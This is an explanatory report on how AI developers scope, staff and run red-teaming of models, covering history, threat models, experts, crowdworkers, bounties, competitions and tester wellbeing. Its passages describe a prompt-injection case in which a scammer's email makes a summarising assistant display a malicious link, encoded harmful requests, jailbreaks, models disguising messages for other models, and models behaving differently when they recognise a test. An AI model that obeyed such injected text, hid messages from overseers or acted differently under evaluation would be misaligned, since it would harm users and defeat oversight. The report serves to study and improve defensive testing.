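# How frontier AI developers manage red teaming

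## What is red teaming at an AI developer, and how did it get there?

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or programs look for ways to misuse an AI model or system, or to make it fail, so that its developer can deal with the weaknesses. A 2023 US executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and OpenAI's staff quote that definition in their own account of red teaming. However, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of industry cases and the research literature, found significant open questions about what AI red teaming precisely means.

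Red teaming is organized into exercises (OpenAI calls them "campaigns"), each with a stated target, team, period and scope. The scope fixes which system and harms the testers examine, which attackers they imagine, what access they get and what is off limits. It is based on a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, to whom and by what means. A finding is a documented failure, with a severity rating and the evidence someone else needs to reproduce it. The developer responds with safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and someone at the company has to decide whether to accept it.

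### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game used by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. Red teaming then became a profession within cybersecurity, with written rules of engagement, shared tools and agreed procedures for disclosing flaws responsibly.

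The armed forces also used the term more broadly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, covers any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions, including devil's advocates as well as mock enemies. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with such teams "mixed at best". Most of the failures the board lists come from poor management. Some teams never got a clear objective. Others lost their independence to the bureaucracy, tried to guess what the sponsor wanted to hear, or were so far from the decision that they became outside critics with little influence.

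The board recommends "top cover", meaning support from leaders senior enough that the team can raise unwelcome issues. The team should be independent of the programme it challenges but accountable for being relevant, timely and discreet. The organisation also needs a process for seriously considering the results while there is still time to act on them, though no one has to accept them.

Two of the board's cases show how much this matters. Since the early 1970s, a US Navy programme had looked for ways an enemy could threaten American missile submarines. It had stable funding and detailed access to its target, and it answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's chain of command who could order corrections. The board credits these arrangements for the Navy programme's long life. The other case is a missile-defence project that had small groups of young engineers design ways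 to defeat the American system without classified information about it. They built working countermeasures, several of which flew in tests, but the board could not tell whether the project had much effect on the missile-defence programme.

Micah Zenko, who wrote the book *Red Team*, came to much the same view. Small Wars Journal's review of the book describes "The Boss Must Buy In" as probably the most important of its six principles. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, Zenko adds that leaders praise dissent in the abstract but seldom cultivate it, and that organisations would much rather study their rivals than themselves. He says these observations apply mainly to red teams that challenge decisions, and less to those that probe for vulnerabilities. Red teams at AI developers mostly probe for vulnerabilities. But their findings on an unreleased model inform the decision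 whether to release it, and the company has strong commercial reasons to do so, so the lesson seems to carry over well.

### What changes when the target is an AI

An AI red team has to consider ordinary users as well as the malicious intruders that conventional security teams plan for, because a chatbot can produce something harmful for a person who meant no harm. In an August 2023 post about its AI red team, Microsoft gives this as one difference from traditional red teaming. Another is that the same input can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack won't work, so testers repeat their attempts and often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result.

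AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. Programmers can often close a software hole with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out. Defenders therefore layer several imperfect safeguards to try to make attacks harder. This makes a finding about a model more like evidence of how much risk the company still carries than an item on a repair list.

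Sinha and colleagues want the AI and cybersecurity red-teaming professions to merge. They point to a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on the cybersecurity red teaming it grew out of. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the planning stage that precedes a conventional engagement. The review covers only publications, and company teams may well do things they never write up. The opposing view is that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that a security framework would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the AI or the software around it.

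### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to every model and scores the answers. That makes it easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but it can measure only harms that somebody has already thought of. A red team adapts to the system it is testing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team asked whether a persuasive language model could run scams by itself, then connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration. The paper argues that existing safety benchmarks cannot cover a capability this new because the harm has no agreed definition yet.

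The two methods can also give different results for the same safeguard. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models given a written prompt steering them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt had looked effective on the company's earlier fixed tests, but when people actively tried to get round it, the prompted models were not significantly harder to break than plain ones.

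Red teaming also leads to new benchmarks. Outside testers of GPT-4o, a voice-capable model OpenAI released in 2024, found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built safeguards against this and an automated test for it, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). A growing problem for both red teams and benchmarks is evaluation awareness, in which a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it does in real use.

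An audit checks whether the facts match a claim or a rule, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported or meets the standard it signed up to. An auditor can do this without attacking anything. Red teamers try to break the model, which they can do without reading the company's policies. The same outside testers (people or organizations the developer does not employ) may do both, most obviously in an embedded assessment, where they work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

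### Models, systems and methods

Ahmad and colleagues define a model as the trained algorithm, and a system as one or more models together with the hardware, software, data inputs and interface around them. Testing the model early shows what it can do and how people might misuse it, while testing the system shows what a user or attacker would encounter. Microsoft did both for Bing Chat, the search assistant it launched in February 2023. Specialists first tested GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Bing Chat used, and then a team of dozens spent hundreds of hours testing the whole search product.

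Testing at one level cannot replace testing at the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application in which an outdated software component gave attackers a route to internal resources. Questioning the model would not have revealed this flaw. Risk also depends on use, since a model that is harmless enough as a creative-writing aid can be dangerous when a hospital uses it to summarise patient records. Majumdar and colleagues complain that developers test things they have already built, whereas red teaming in its original sense would begin by asking whether to build them. That is a fair description of the older military practice, but few companies would let a testing team decide whether to build a product.

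Testers work by hand, with automation, or with both. In manual testing, people write the inputs and judge the results. In automated testing, AI models or templates generate the attacks, and other programs often grade the answers. A common way to combine the two is to have a model produce thousands of variations on attacks that people have devised. Microsoft built a tool called PyRIT for this purpose when it had more products than its staff could test by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found in early 2025 that automated grading worked well for simple matters such as hate speech but was less reliable for medicine, cybersecurity and questions about weapons, where they turned to specialists.

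### The life of a model and the people around it

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, saving versions called checkpoints along the way. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Engineers then add the filters, monitoring and tools that turn it into a product. The company's own staff and systems often begin using the model at this point or earlier, which is called internal deployment. This matters for testing because a model with access to company computers can do damage there well before any customer sees it. Public release follows, sometimes starting with a small group of early users. The developer usually publishes a system card with the release, a document that reports the model's testing and safeguards. The model and the product around it keep changing after release, so earlier findings go out of date.

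Red teaming involves many parts of the company. Research teams train the model, and product teams build what customers use. Safety staff work out which harms to test for, and security staff guard the model and know how intruders operate. Lawyers handle issues such as confidentiality and intellectual property, which can prevent the company from using outside testers at all. Executives decide whether to release the model, and the board of directors oversees them. In many companies, executives make this decision under a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to required safeguards.

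Developers differ on whether red teaming includes fixing the problems it finds. Ganguli and colleagues count updating the model as part of red teaming. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them and have the resources to do so. That division leaves the testers free to criticise, but their findings have no effect until another department acts on them.

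Some companies hold a formal review after testing and before launch. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board that the company ran with OpenAI, under procedures dating from 2021. The board reviewed models that crossed agreed capability thresholds before their first release, and staff prepared detailed documents for the review. It reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

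### From 2018 to 2023

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, drawing on its existing red teams. The early work was close to ordinary security. The team looked for conventional software flaws and for inputs that fooled the image classifiers and similar models of the time. Harmful content became a larger part of the job as language models spread into products.

OpenAI brought in outside experts in particular fields to red team DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. Its earlier risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex had been more preliminary. The experts found a way around the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before the launch.

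Anthropic's study of the same year took nearly the opposite approach to recruitment. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 crowdworkers of unknown expertise, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to get a chatbot to behave badly in open-ended conversation. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four levels of safety treatment. Models trained on human feedback became harder to break as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. At every size, the most resistant models used a filter that picked the least harmful of sixteen candidate answers, though they tended to resist by being evasive. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data reflect the habits of a fairly small group. The researchers left "harmful" undefined and relied on each worker's judgement.

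That approach was inadequate for weapons risks. In July 2023, several developers made voluntary commitments at the White House that included internal and external security testing. Microsoft (2023) promised that before it released any new, highly capable model it had trained, independent outside experts would red team it for dangerous capabilities, among other things. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published five days after the White House announcement, describes six months' work with biosecurity specialists. The specialists first defined the threat model: which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers must be before they matter. They then spent more than 150 hours with the model, using a secure interface without the monitoring that covered the public version.

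They found that the model could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. Anthropic judged that such answers would probably give an attacker little help at the time, but that this help was growing fast. It reported that changes in training and added filters reduced the help substantially. It also set out to turn the specialists' knowledge into automated tests it could rerun on later models. The detailed results were too sensitive to publish, so readers outside the company had to take its summary largely on trust.

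## Who decides what a red team tests, and how?

The developer's own staff usually make the first decisions about what a red team will test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal teams choose the first priorities because they see early test results and know how the company built the model. Outside testers can then add to these priorities or make them more specific. Critics object that a company that sets its own test can leave out questions it hasn't thought of or would rather not ask.

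### From open questions to hypotheses

OpenAI's published process for a red-teaming campaign has four steps. Staff first choose testers to suit the campaign's goals and the areas they most want to examine. They then decide which versions of the model the testers will get. Next, they give the testers an interface, instructions and a format for writing up results. Finally, they analyse the data and turn it into repeatable tests. Most of the scoping happens in the first step, when staff ask what they still don't know about the model and which threat models the testers should keep in mind. For example, they might ask whether a new ability to run code lets the model do damage that its predecessor could only describe.

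A threat model turns such a question into a scenario with a particular attacker or accident. The attacker's resources matter a great deal, and researchers make very different assumptions about them. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that some researchers imagined an attacker who could only type prompts, while others imagined one who could tamper with the training data or had enough computing power to search for attacks automatically. They suggest that researchers state and defend these assumptions.

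*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes a separate written specification for each class of attacker, from persistent groups without state backing to the best-funded states. A red team would need insider credentials, physical access to buildings and detailed knowledge of the system to imitate the best-funded states. Even a skilled team would learn little about that threat if it had only a chat window. Some exercises have no threat model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats a recommendation that AI red teams make threat modelling a formal step.

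No company can test everything, so staff rank the areas to test. OpenAI's staff consider where they expect the model to have improved, where earlier models broke content rules, and how people will probably use the new one. They gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and to misleading pictures and biased depictions of people for the image generator DALL-E 3.

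Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area a question or hypothesis that covers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" An instruction to "test cybersecurity" gives a tester nowhere to begin. The claim that an untrained person could use the model to write convincing fraudulent messages to a company's staff is something a tester can check. Their paper lists sixteen areas with sample questions, which they expect the testers to help reshape. In shortened form, they are:

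| Area | What the testers try to find out |
|---|---|
| Natural sciences | What the model can do, and where its limits would be risky if people relied on it |
| Software writing and design | What programs it can write, and where it falls short |
| Cybersecurity | Whether it helps attackers or defenders, for instance in finding flaws or writing targeted fraudulent messages |
| Privacy | Whether it reveals private information or helps someone else find it |
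| Medicine | Whether it is overconfident, invents citations or has other limits that matter in healthcare |
| Law | The same questions for legal work |
| Tool use | Whether browsing, running code or making purchases adds new risks |
| Dangerous planning | Whether it helps people plan attacks, get illegal materials or evade protections |
| Politics and elections | How it could help with campaign material, voter targeting and forecasts of opinion |
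| Bias and fairness | Whether it treats groups differently, especially in hiring, education and credit |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Whether it makes such threats easier to create |
| AI research and development | Whether it can advance AI research and training |
| Situational awareness and autonomous replication | Whether it shows awareness of its own situation or could copy itself unaided |
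| Violence and self-harm | Whether it refuses to support them |
| Controversial questions | Whether it leaves out valid points of view |
| Persuasion | Whether it argues better on sensitive topics or forms emotional attachments more readily |

For several of the original questions, testers consider whether the model changes the speed, cost or accuracy of a harmful activity, or the expertise it takes. This comparison is sensible because a model that repeats a textbook may add little to the danger. Some of the entries, though, are topics more than hypotheses. The entry on elections, for example, doesn't specify which uses would be harmful, and campaign staff legally write leaflets and target voters every day.

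### Working back from the harm

Microsoft's red team describes each operation using five components, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology: the system under test, the actor the team imitates (an attacker or an ordinary user), the actor's tactics and techniques, the weakness that lets them succeed, and the impact. In their example, a scammer (the actor) sends hidden instructions in a message to someone whose AI assistant summarises email. The assistant follows the instructions and displays a malicious link, because language models are bad at distinguishing their operator's instructions from text they should only read. If the user clicks the link, the scammer might steal data or install harmful software.

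The team decides what to test by starting with impact, the last item in this list. Testers ask what could go wrong, then work back to the ways someone might cause it. If they started from a favourite attack, they could easily end up with one that is clever but threatens nobody. To anticipate impacts, they look at what the system can do and where people will use it, which is the first of the paper's eight lessons. New abilities can create new weaknesses. For example, a larger model that can interpret encoded text can also interpret an encoded harmful request that a smaller model could not.

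The second lesson is that simple attacks often work, so a red team that considers only mathematically sophisticated attackers will miss more likely ones. The other six lessons are that red teaming differs from benchmarking, automation helps cover more risks, people remain essential, harms such as bias are widespread but hard to measure, language models amplify old security risks and add new ones, and securing AI systems is never finished.

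OpenAI's list of subject areas suits a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can fully predict. Microsoft's approach works best for a product with a known purpose, where testers can say who might get hurt. A developer that sells both models and products probably needs both.

### What counts as a failure

Testers need to know what counts as a failure, and people disagree about it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews, mostly with practitioners, and observation of three public red-teaming events, in a collaboration between the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. One industry practitioner told the researchers that a failure is a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened", a definition that doesn't specify whose judgment counts.

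Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey separates "consentive" risks, which people agree are unacceptable, from "dissentive" ones, whose definition or seriousness they dispute. Leaking private data belongs to the first group and hate speech to the second. Of the 104 research papers classified, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues considered this a poor use of effort, since some of the disputed outputs are acceptable in context. That seems too harsh, because hate speech can do real damage even if people disagree about what counts as hate speech. But the distinction is useful when writing a red team's scope, because a disputed risk needs a written rule and a person who can settle arguments, while a short definition may be enough for an agreed one.

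OpenAI decides part of what counts as a failure after the testing. Staff check which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. Where no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. A new kind of problem is therefore not excluded from the results just because no rule covers it, but OpenAI can also see an awkward result before deciding whether it was a failure. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 question bank for planning an exercise would limit that freedom, because organisers who follow it set their criteria for success and their threshold of acceptable risk before they start.

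### Instructions and reports

OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model or product and its existing safeguards, explain how to use the interface, and list the priority risks. The company often lets testers try what they like in exploratory campaigns, but it specifies the areas and threat models in advance for more structured ones.

Practitioners told Singh and colleagues about the drawbacks of each approach. Open instructions can leave known harms untested. In 2023, the organisers of a large public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried to prevent this by giving participants 21 categories of harm. But one practitioner had noticed that people with a list tend to rely on it, even when organisers encourage them to look further. Another objected that when a company defines harm, it overrides the values of people it recruited for their different views.

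Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of instructions matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including their length, how narrowly they named a risk, whether they gave examples, and how much time they allowed (from thirty minutes to two weeks). They then took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed these 45 versions against five models, making 22,500 attempts.

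Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. But they succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The level of detail made little difference on average but mattered a lot in some cases. Against one heavily guarded model, narrowing the target from physical harm in general to loss of life cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.1%, apparently because the narrower requests triggered more refusals.

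The evidence on examples and definitions is limited because both features came with the original five sets of instructions, and something else about those sets could explain the difference. The attackers were programs, and people may respond differently to instructions. Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to compare two developers' attack success rates without seeing what each told its testers.

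The reporting format also affects what the company can do with the results. OpenAI usually asks testers for the exact input and output, the type of problem, a risk rating, and notes on how they chose the rating. Staff can then add good examples to their automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues expect that this format will need to change as testers move to long conversations and models that use other software, because a single input and output will no longer show what happened.

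### Broad exploration and narrow expertise

After an open-ended red-teaming exercise with crowdworkers, Anthropic staff grouped the attacks by theme to see where the models were weakest (Anthropic, 2022). The workers rated their misinformation attacks as more successful than their attacks about digital piracy. A developer could use such a pattern to decide what to monitor first.

A broad exercise like this tends to miss what is hard to test. Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that testers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas might go untested. Crowdworkers also can't usually judge whether a technical answer is correct. The biosecurity specialists Anthropic worked with in 2023 could judge this, but the company estimated that such work takes at least 100 hours in each field. Anthropic finished the project with more experiments to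 run than it had at the start, including one to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine.

Narrow testing has its own gaps. When Anthropic compared its methods in June 2024, it valued expert testing for its depth but found it hard to scale, as Lazzaro reported in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024). Such testing covers little ground and often turns up isolated failures that reveal little about a model's safety in most everyday use. It also cannot find a danger in a field for which nobody thought to hire an expert.

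Open-ended red teaming can help find unknown risks if its purpose is clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' safety frameworks partly on this kind of testing. One developer scored 7% on this. Its framework mentioned adversarial testing and subject-matter experts but gave little detail about the method or the expertise required. The assessors wanted an explicit commitment to look for new kinds of risk and for changes in familiar ones.

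The two approaches can also be used in sequence. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text, and OpenAI then built specific tests of whether one model could disguise a message for another to read. It makes sense to explore widely when a model has new abilities, and to spend expensive expert time on dangers that are already plausible and severe.

### The blind-spot objection

Red teaming can't show that a model is free of harms nobody looked for, so a developer that chooses the scope also chooses which harms could be missed. The staff who write the list of harms to test may share the assumptions of those who built the model, and they work for a company that wants to release it. An outsider who reads the results can't easily tell which questions the staff dropped. In a 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, changing the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of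 a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model (about 1.31). These figures are rough because the experiment covered only three kinds of harm and five models.

Singh and colleagues found that practitioners worried that testers who know too little about a model won't know where to look, and that those who know it well can become complacent and keep checking for known kinds of failure. One participant, a community college student at DEF CON, asked a model about her small home town in India and got only generalities. A list of things to test drawn up at a company's head office might have missed that gap.

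The scope can also be too narrow when red teams concentrate on technical flaws in models. Majumdar and colleagues criticise this focus, given decades of broader practice in security. Singh and colleagues likewise want exercises to examine how an organisation builds and deploys a system, because routine decisions in that work can also lead to failures. Few companies will want a red team to examine their own management, however.

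The usual reply is that insiders know best where a model's capabilities have changed, because they have watched its training and seen results that nobody else has. Outsiders starting from nothing would waste much of their time rediscovering what insiders already know. Outside experts can then add to the insiders' list of what to test, drawing on their own knowledge or on what they find as they test.

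This is a good argument for letting insiders write the first draft, but a weaker answer to the objection, because the company picks the experts after it has picked the priorities and may never invite someone who would have raised a neglected subject. It would be better to let outsiders propose hypotheses before the company recruits its testers. Another useful step, which Feffer and colleagues suggested in 2024, would be for reports to list the significant risks a team knowingly left untested. This would take little effort, although it wouldn't reveal risks that nobody had thought of. The interviews and surveys don't show how often a developer's choice of scope has caused it to miss something serious, so the size of the problem is unknown.

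### A scope for an email assistant

Suppose a company plans to launch an assistant that reads a customer's email, drafts replies, and sends them once the customer approves. Its one-page scope might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant as customers will get it, with its filters and approval screen, connected to test mailboxes |
| Open question | What can a stranger make the assistant do just by sending an email? |
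| First hypothesis | A scammer's email makes the assistant leak private messages, which harms the customer and everyone who has written to them |
| Second hypothesis | A paying customer uses the assistant to send convincing fraud to many people |
| Third hypothesis | The assistant misunderstands a vague request and prepares a private message for the wrong person, with no attacker involved |
| Fourth hypothesis | Someone holding the customer's unlocked phone uses the assistant to search years of mail in minutes |
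| Clear violations | Mail leaves the account without approval; the approval screen misstates the text or recipient; the assistant poses as a real organisation to obtain money or passwords |
| Disputed cases | The policy lead rules on these within two working days and records the reason |
| Team and time | Four testers for two weeks, with a fifth of their hours free for anything the hypotheses leave out |
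| Report for each finding | The full exchange, the mailbox contents, the number of attempts and successes, the hypothesis it concerns (or "new"), and a severity rating with reasons |

The first hypothesis has priority because any stranger could try the attack, and the harm would reach people who never chose to use the product. The scope also needs a list of exclusions:

| Excluded | Reason |
|---|---|
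| Real customers' mailboxes and outside addresses | Testers could expose private mail or send fraudulent messages to strangers |
| The email provider's servers | Another company owns them and hasn't agreed to an attack |
| The model's knowledge of weapons | Specialists test this in a separate exercise |
| Attacks by company insiders or hostile states | Four testers without inside access can't imitate them realistically |
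| Customer requests in languages other than English and Spanish | The product will launch only in these two |
| Whether customers read the approval screen | This needs a study of ordinary users |

Writing down the reasons helps the company notice when an exclusion no longer makes sense. The weapons exclusion makes sense only if the specialists tested the same version of the model. The language exclusion ends when the product launches in a third language. Even before then, it can't apply to incoming mail, because a scammer can write in any language. Test mailboxes are also much tidier than a real mailbox with ten years of mail in it. A small trial with staff volunteers could cover some of that difference.

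The approval screen may be the most important exclusion. Singh and colleagues' interviewees noted that red teamers behave like adversarial users, so their results don't represent normal use. A tester looking for problems will read every word before approving a message, but a busy customer may not. If the user study finds that most people approve messages without reading them, the screen offers little protection, and the company should raise the severity of any finding that relied on it.

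## Who does the testing?

The scope of an exercise largely determines who can carry it out. A security engineer could test most of the hypotheses about the email assistant, but judging whether a fraudulent Spanish message would fool anyone requires a fluent Spanish speaker. The largest developers use permanent staff, outside experts, crowdworkers, volunteers, people competing for prizes, and AI models trained to attack other models. They often use several of these to test the same model.

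### Permanent teams

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024, or roughly twenty operations a year. An in-house team working at this pace gets to know the company's systems and can use what it learned from one product on the next. It can also start testing a model before the company is ready to show it to outsiders.

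Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes the company's Frontier Red Team as a "small, focused technical research team" in its policy organisation. The team stress-tests models to find out the full extent of what they can do, but Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also lists projects such as proving security properties of open-source software and scanning it for vulnerabilities. The size of a company's red team is therefore a poor guide to how many people tested a particular model. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes the team as also "burnishing the company's reputation for safety".

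*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that staff testers usually understand how models work but may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and that their jobs don't reward them for getting it. They may also be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or raise concerns in public. A company that wants more varied views may rely unfairly on its few employees from minority groups. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, but they say they used no internal Microsoft information.

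### Experts on contract

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. Gillespie and colleagues put the number of experts at more than 50, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers introduced biases and had probably influenced how they interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. OpenAI later named dozens of GPT-4o's red teamers in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

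At first OpenAI recruited experts separately for each major release. In 2023 it invited applications for a standing Red Teaming Network, a list of people it could call on at any stage of a model's development. The invitation named 26 fields, from chemistry and child safety to finance and linguistics. OpenAI wanted people with proven expertise and no conflicts of interest, and it favoured applicants from varied regions and those who spoke more than one language. It didn't require experience with AI. Members could commit as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI would choose among them for each project.

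A list like this helps developers find a specialist quickly, but someone who spends five hours a year on the work will barely learn how a model behaves. Twenty people giving five hours each could supply the 100 hours that Anthropic considered the minimum for one field, though none of them would gain as much experience as one person who worked all 100 hours.

Few people know both a specialist field and how to test a model. A chemist who fails to get a dangerous answer may not know how to use the model well. An engineer may get an answer but not know whether it is correct. OpenAI expected the second problem to grow, because testers need more knowledge to judge the output of more capable models (*Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, 2024). For its o1 models, OpenAI had scientists assess plans for biological experiments and advice on laboratory safety. Pairing each specialist with an employee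 who knows the model well would be a sensible way around the shortage, although it would take up the time of two scarce people.

OpenAI promised to pay network members for each project but advertised no rate. Gillespie and colleagues describe other arrangements in which experts receive free use of the model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Such terms favour people whose employers will pay for their time, and probably discourage the independent specialists a company most needs to hear from.

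Members of OpenAI's network work under non-disclosure agreements, and some projects stay confidential indefinitely. They can still publish their other research, and OpenAI says it has published many of their findings. Confidentiality protects unreleased products and keeps attacks that work away from people who would misuse them. But it makes it hard for experts to show what they did or compare working conditions with testers elsewhere.

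### Languages and regions

Ahmad and colleagues suggest varying a team's professional background, education, age, gender, location and languages to suit the model. Languages need separate attention because a model's safety training may not cover all of them. Microsoft, for example, did the later stage of training for its Phi-3.5 models, which includes safety, only in English. Its red team then tested the models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well.

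That is encouraging, but all four languages have plenty of written material for a model to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less of it need further study. They also warn that definitions of harm vary with politics and culture, so translating an English test isn't enough. A remark that looks harmless in translation may be a familiar ethnic insult in one country, and only someone who knows that country is likely to think of testing for it.

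### Crowdworkers and volunteers

Crowdworkers can produce many attacks cheaply. In the 2022 Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues, 307 of the 324 workers came from Mechanical Turk, where the researchers paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which put their pay at or above California's minimum wage of $15. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. At the Mechanical Turk rates, the study's nearly 39,000 attacks would have cost roughly $60,000 to $75,000 in pay.

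The workers were all in the United States. Of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white and only one as Hispanic, and none was under 25. Some workers were much better than others at breaking models. A group like this is useful for learning what ordinary people will try and for producing examples to train safeguards, but its tests provide little evidence of how the same model would respond to a teenager in Lagos.

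Companies increasingly buy red-teaming work from data vendors, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues warn that outsourcing makes the work harder to trace and workers' legal protections harder to enforce. Smaller developers that can't afford an internal team may hire specialist safety firms.

Volunteers can make the pool of testers more varied. More than 2,000 people took part in the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, where the organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices and even children to join in. But such events take a lot of organising and depend on companies to provide access to their models and act on the results. Gillespie and colleagues also think it can become exploitative to ask people from marginalised groups to relive their experience of prejudice for a company's benefit, particularly without pay.

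### Bounties and public competitions

In a bug bounty, a company pays people only for the valid flaws they report, which lets it get many attempts from people it could never have hired. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a public bounty for the model drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets around the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

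These figures suggest that the safeguards were hard to break, but 1,000 hours is only about half a year's work for one full-time employee. The rate of 100 attempts an hour suggests that participants automated many attempts or kept them very short. A bounty's rules also affect the results. If the prize is for universal jailbreaks, participants have little reason to report a subtle bias or bad medical advice.

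Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs public competitions in which participants attack models from several developers without knowing which is which. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes.

A minority of participants take the winnings. In one tally on the tracker, covering 26 models, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model. Work was similarly concentrated among a minority of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022. The number of participants can therefore overstate how much skilled testing a model received.

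Competitions are good for comparing models because the same people attack all of them under the same rules. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. A company that tests only its own model can't easily tell whether attacks rarely succeed because the model is resistant or because the testers are weak.

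### What the work does to people

Testers may spend their days pretending to be abusers, racists or terrorists, then reading and documenting the model's responses. One red teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues suggested a motto for the profession: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." At DEF CON in 2024, four of Meta's red teamers asked their audience to be kind to people who do this job.

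*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teamers' mental health should count as a workplace safety issue. It cites interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which testers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant vigilance and moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. One person described the job as "scarring their brain for money". Testers felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work.

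Pendse and colleagues also draw on research into similar work. In a survey of 188 content moderators, who review disturbing posts for online platforms, 93.1% had moderate to severe levels of lasting distress. Red teamers are more actively involved because they have to provoke the harmful material themselves. In one experiment, people who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew it wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when they communicated with the learner only by text.

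None of this shows how common serious harm is among red teamers. Gillespie and colleagues found little direct research in 2024, and Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on parallels with other occupations. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 mostly enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. But they chose their own topics and could stop whenever they liked, which a full-time specialist in child abuse material can't easily do.

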